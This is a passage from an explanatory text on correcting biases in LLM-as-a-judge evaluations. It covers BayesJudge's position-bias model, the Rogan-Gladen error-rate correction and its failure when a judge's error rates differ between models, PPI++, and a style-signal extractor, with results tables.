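BayesJudge, by Zhang and colleagues, also allows for mistakes by human raters. Besides the judge's slot advantage $\beta$, the model includes a table for each rater with the probabilities that the rater reports A, tie or B given each possible underlying verdict. It estimates these tables, $\beta$ and the preference on each pair together, and updates them as new judgments arrive. For each pair, it gives probabilities for A, tie and B.

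When the judge's probabilities are available, averaging the log-odds over both orders removes the slot advantage. The model is more useful when the judge gives only letters, because it can learn $\beta$ from many pairs and use it to interpret each verdict. For example, a judge with $\beta = -2$ would pick the first of two equally good answers only about 2% of the time when it names a winner. A verdict for the first slot from this judge is therefore strong evidence that the first answer is better, while a verdict for the second slot is very weak evidence for the second answer.

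Correcting scores after the verdict requires judgments in both orders, several labels from each rater, and the option to call a tie. Without ties, the labels don't distinguish a clear preference from indifference. If 60% of raters choose A when they have to pick a winner, it could be that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. The data would be the same if 36% preferred A, 24% preferred B, and the other 40% saw no difference and split 60/40 between A and B.

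On artificial data with known biases, the model correctly distinguished an unbiased judge from a biased one. When Zhang and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at zero, the probability the model assigned to new judgments fell by a factor of about 1.7, while ignoring human error made hardly any difference. Since the data came from the same kind of model, these results show that the method can find a bias of the form it assumes.

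For a test on real data, they used the SummEval summaries, with labels from three experts and five crowdworkers and verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. They hid one rater's labels at a time and predicted them from the rest:

| Method | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.3% | 42.3% |
| Without the other human labels | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Without the judge | 43.7% | 68.9% |
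| Majority vote of the other people | 44.8% | 64.7% |

Adding the judge made the model much better at predicting experts and much worse at predicting crowdworkers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, apparently agrees more with the experts, who are outnumbered on the panel, so adding it shifts the model's estimate of the true preference towards them. Most of the gain for experts comes from simply including the judge's verdicts, and these figures don't isolate the benefit of correcting the judge's position bias.

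A developer could use the model's uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to human graders. Human disagreement averaged 0.84, on a scale that ends at 1.10, for the fifth of pairs with the highest uncertainty, and 0.42 for the fifth with the lowest. But the model accounts for only one judge bias, position, so it would still count a preference for long answers as quality. Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension with a term for length, which would face the same objection as style control.

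### Correcting for the judge's error rate

When a judge marks answers as right or wrong, its overall pass rate can be corrected if its error rates are known. Let $\theta$ be the share of a model's answers that are really correct. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the correct answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of the wrong ones, so it mistakenly passes the other $1 - q_0$. Its total pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

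Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives $p = (1-q_0) + \theta(q_0+q_1-1)$, and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 60% of the answers, with $q_1 = 0.85$ and $q_0 = 0.75$. Then $\theta = 0.35/0.60 = 0.583$, so about 58% of the answers are correct. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when it works for language models used as judges.

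The error rates come from a sample of answers that people have checked, and the sample has to be fairly large. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the uncertainty in $q_1$ and $q_0$ alone gives the corrected estimate of 58% a margin of about 9 points either way. The correction changed the score by less than 2 points, so the uncorrected 60% may well be closer to the truth.

The denominator, $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The formula divides every error in the numerator by $J$, so a 3-point error in the pass rate becomes 5 points when $J = 0.6$ and 30 points when $J = 0.1$.

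If a judge has the same error rates for two models, the difference between the pass rates it gives them is $J$ times the true difference. Apart from chance, this makes the gap look smaller but keeps the models in the right order. The correction restores the size of the gap.

This fails when the judge's error rates differ between models, as they do if a judge is more lenient with its own answers. Suppose two models are each right half the time. The judge has the error rates above for model A, but rejects only 55% of model B's wrong answers. It therefore passes 55% of A's answers and 65% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 50% for A and 67% for B, which widens the false gap from 10 points to 17.

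Fiedler found this problem on real exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of how many percentage points Gemma leads by:

| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
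| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, both judges ranked the weaker model higher, and the correction with shared error rates made this mistake much worse. Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the result was too uncertain to use, with a 95% interval from −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large.

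PPI++, the method in the last column, starts from the share of correct answers in the checked sample and uses the judge to adjust for an unusual sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}}).$$

Suppose humans check a sample of answers and find 57% correct, while the judge passes 58% of that sample and 62% of all answers. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest, so PPI++ raises the estimate, to 59.4% with $\lambda = 0.6$. For a poor judge, $\lambda$ is near zero, which leaves the human result almost unchanged instead of magnifying the judge's errors. The method needs a separate checked sample for every model.

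PPI++ came closest in mathematics and was the only method that identified the correct leader in biology, though it overestimated the lead by about 10 points. With judges this weak, PPI++ depends almost entirely on the checked answers, which may not have been typical of the rest.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, with their uncertainty. A large difference rules out shared error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that they are safe to use. In mathematics, the difference was statistically compatible with zero for both judges, yet correcting with shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically equal.

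### Giving the judge a style signal first

These corrections need many verdicts, human labels or both, and when a judge scores a single text, most of them can't specify what it should ignore. SciStyleExtractor, which Ji and colleagues built alongside SciStyleBench, acts before the verdict. A small model reads the research idea and outputs the type of style, how far it departs from neutral writing, and an instruction such as not to reward extra words. The judge, which is not modified, receives this output with the idea and then gives its scores.

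Ji and colleagues trained the extractor, a version of Qwen3.5 4B, on 2,000 pairs. During training, they compared the judge's scores when it received the extractor's signal with its scores when it received an ideal one, and adjusted the extractor to bring the two closer. These are the averages for the four general-purpose judges:

| Method | Style Bias Index | Better substance scored higher | Plain good idea beat persuasive weak one |
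|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |
| Signal from an untrained model | 1.00 | not given | 85% |
| Signal from SciStyleExtractor | 0.50 | 76% | 90% |

An untrained language model can also describe the style, but its signals made the judges overcorrect. The judges scored the persuasive weak ideas lower, as intended, but their scores also changed much more when only the style differed.

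Even with the trained extractor, the lower average for style bias depends on one judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The index fell for that judge and Qwen3.5 4B but rose for DeepSeek V3.2, from 0.37 to 0.49, and for Qwen3.5 27B, from 0.28 to 0.51. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the average would have risen from 0.43 to 0.46.

The judges improve most clearly at recognising better substance, which is surprising because the signal is about style. Perhaps the signal helps them discount style and give more weight to content. The extractor may also have learned to detect traces of the rewriting that made some ideas hollow or flawed. If so, it would help less with ideas that people wrote themselves.
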